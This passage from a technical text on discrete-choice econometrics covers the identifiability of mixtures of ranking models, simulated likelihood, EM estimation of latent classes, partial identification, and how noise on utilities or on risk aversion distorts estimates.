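| Menus used | two or three options | all n options, or all but one |
| Number of probabilities looked up | about 6n | about 3n |
| Observations needed | of order 1/ε² | of order n³/ε² |

The algorithm for unequal classes assumes that mixtures over some small number of options are always identified. Both sample sizes also depend on the assumption that no option is chosen far less often than the others. Tang leaves open how to estimate unknown class sizes efficiently, and whether small menus would be enough.

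*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that mixtures of two classes are almost always identified from choices between pairs, from menus of three options, or from complete rankings. The result for pairs is consistent with Chierichetti and colleagues, because the classes with weights w(x) and 1/w(x) are one of the exceptions. Identification also requires enough options. Four are too few for choices between pairs, because two sets of Luce weights and the size of one class make seven unknowns, and there are only six pairs. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

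Mixtures with more classes are harder to identify. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that when people report complete rankings, a mixture of k classes is not identified in general if there are 2k − 1 options or fewer, so four classes need at least eight. They warn that with fewer options than this, analysts have to check whether their estimates are the only ones possible before interpreting them. For comparisons of pairs, *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) gives an example in which three classes remain undetermined even if each answer shows exactly how much more a person values one option than the other.

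Repeated choices by the same people help here too. Suppose there are two classes, and each chooses a over b with its own fixed probability. With one choice per person, an analyst observes only the share choosing a, but there are three unknowns, the two probabilities and the size of one class. With three choices per person, the shares of people who choose a in none, one, two or all three of them provide three independent numbers, which is just enough. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) states the general rule that 2C − 1 observations per person are necessary and sufficient to identify a mixture of C classes. This requires that people stay in the same class and that their noise be independent from one choice to the next.

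### Simulated likelihood

The integral in the mixed logit formula usually has no closed form, so analysts approximate it by simulation. They assume a family of distributions for the coefficients, often normal, and start with a trial mean and spread. For each person, they draw many sets of coefficients from the trial distribution, calculate the logit probability of the person's actual choice under each set, and average these probabilities. They then adjust the mean and spread to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

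The method uses the logarithm of the simulated average, which is biased even though the average itself is not. This bias disappears as the sample grows only if the number of draws per person grows faster than the square root of the number of people. McFadden and Train also discuss the method of simulated moments, which compares predicted and actual choices directly. It works with a fixed number of draws but is generally less precise.

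McFadden and Train's main application uses a survey in which 4,654 people each chose among six vehicles that ran on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity. They estimate the model with 250 simulation draws per person. Even with that many draws, the usual formula understates the standard errors by 10 to 20 percent, so they recommend a more robust one.

The estimated coefficient on vehicle size has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 7.5. Taken literally, the normal distribution implies that 42 percent of people would prefer a smaller vehicle with otherwise identical features. The coefficient on luggage space implies that 39 percent would prefer less of it. McFadden and Train suspect that the large spreads reflect not only tastes but also unrecorded features that similar vehicles share. An analyst who read these percentages as population shares might therefore infer preference types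 that do not exist.

McFadden and Train also propose a test of whether people's tastes differ, which requires only an ordinary logit estimate and some extra variables. In simulations with 1,000 people, the test often missed real differences. When half the population cared only about one attribute and half only about another, a test at the 5 percent level detected the difference 40 percent of the time. When one coefficient was −0.5 for half the people and 1.5 for the rest, it detected the difference only 8 percent of the time. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that people have the same tastes.

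### Expectation-maximisation

For latent classes, analysts often use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with a guess at the classes and repeats two steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each person belongs to each class, given the person's choices.
2. Re-estimate each class's utilities, counting each person in proportion to that probability, and set the size of the class to the average probability.

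In the two-class example with λ = 1, a person who chooses *a* once from the full menu belongs to class 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.67 / 0.50, or about 80 percent. If the person chooses *a* three times, the probability rises to 97 percent. Each round of the algorithm makes the observed choices at least as likely as before, and it stops when the improvement becomes negligible.

The result of EM depends on the starting guess. If both classes start with the same utilities, everybody has the same membership probabilities, and the two classes remain identical. From other starting points, EM can stop at a solution that small changes cannot improve, even though a better one exists. Chang and colleagues compared EM with a "greedy" algorithm that solves a sequence of smaller problems. They ran EM with ten random starts and 18 classes, one more than the 17 free choice probabilities for four options.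 For the order 3142, EM still stopped at an error of 0.642, while the greedy algorithm found a model with an error of 0.596.

In *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, Fox, Kim and colleagues propose a way to avoid this. If the analyst lists the candidate types in advance, the predicted choice probabilities are averages of known numbers with unknown weights. The analyst can then estimate the weights by linear regression, constraining them to be nonnegative. However, the method cannot detect a type that is not on the list.

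Class labels also cause difficulty because, as *Rates of Convergence of Maximum Smoothed Log-Likelihood Estimators for Semi-Parametric Multivariate Mixtures* (2025) notes, renaming the classes leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. This is harmless in a single estimate, but if "class 1" means the people who like a in one run and the people who like b in the next, averaging the runs produces a class that resembles neither group. Analysts can avoid this by always listing the larger class first, although that rule is unreliable when the classes are nearly equal in size.

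### How many classes?

Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so analysts usually choose the number of classes by a criterion that penalises extra parameters, such as the Bayesian information criterion. In the canteen, a model with two classes and free utilities for four dishes has seven parameters, and one with three classes has eleven. If the noise is so small that both models fit almost equally well, the criterion selects two classes because that model has fewer parameters, even if the diners really belong to three groups.

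The 2026 paper on logistic regressions uses nonparametric maximum likelihood, which estimates the whole distribution of coefficients without an arbitrary choice of the number of classes in advance. Researchers must still assume the shape of the noise.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari 2020) describes an alternative to settling on one model. The analyst begins with the range of answers the data alone allow, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how each narrows the range. The report for the share of diners who prefer both a to b and c to d would look like this.

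| Assumption | Share |
|---|---|
| Any distribution over preference orders | 20% to 60% |
| Tastes in hot dishes and salads are independent | 36% |
| There are only two preference orders | 60% |

A reader can then see that the data account for the range in the first row and the assumptions for everything after it.

### Noise on utilities and noise on tastes

Logit models add noise to utilities, which can distort estimates of risk aversion. In an example from Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, the more risk-averse of two people chooses the safe option with probability 0.61, while the less risk-averse person chooses it with probability 0.67.

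The lotteries in the section on single-crossing models show how this happens. Lottery s pays $40 for certain, and m pays $30 or $60 with equal probability. We assume that the utility of an amount x, in tens of dollars, is x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. People with ρ above 2 prefer s. To get a logit probability, we multiply the difference in expected utility by 200, which sets the size of the noise. In the last column, the noise instead affects the coefficient. The person draws a value from a logistic distribution centered at ρ and chooses s if the value is above 2.

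| Coefficient ρ | Utility of s minus utility of m | Share choosing s, noise on utility | Share choosing s, noise on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.0017 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

When noise is added to utility, people with a coefficient ρ of 5 choose the safe lottery less often than people with a ρ of 3. A higher ρ makes the utility function flatter at these amounts, so the difference in utility between the lotteries is smaller, while the noise stays the same size. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant would leave their preferences unchanged but would change how often noise leads them to choose the lottery they like less.

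The distortion also makes the coefficient harder to identify. A person who chooses s 59 percent of the time could have a coefficient of 4 or about 2.15, and an analyst who has data on only this pair of lotteries cannot tell which.

With noise on ρ, the share choosing s always rises with risk aversion, because each draw is a complete preference and a higher ρ makes a draw above 2 more likely. This is a single-crossing random utility model. For this pair, an analyst could get the same result by keeping the noise on utility but measuring utility by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds as good as the lottery. The certainty equivalent of s is always $40, while that of m falls as ρ rises.

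A drawback of putting the noise on ρ is that the model gives zero probability to choosing $40 for certain over $50 for certain, because a person prefers the $50 whatever value of ρ they draw. Noise on utility allows for such mistakes, but with noise on ρ, analysts usually need to add a separate probability of error.
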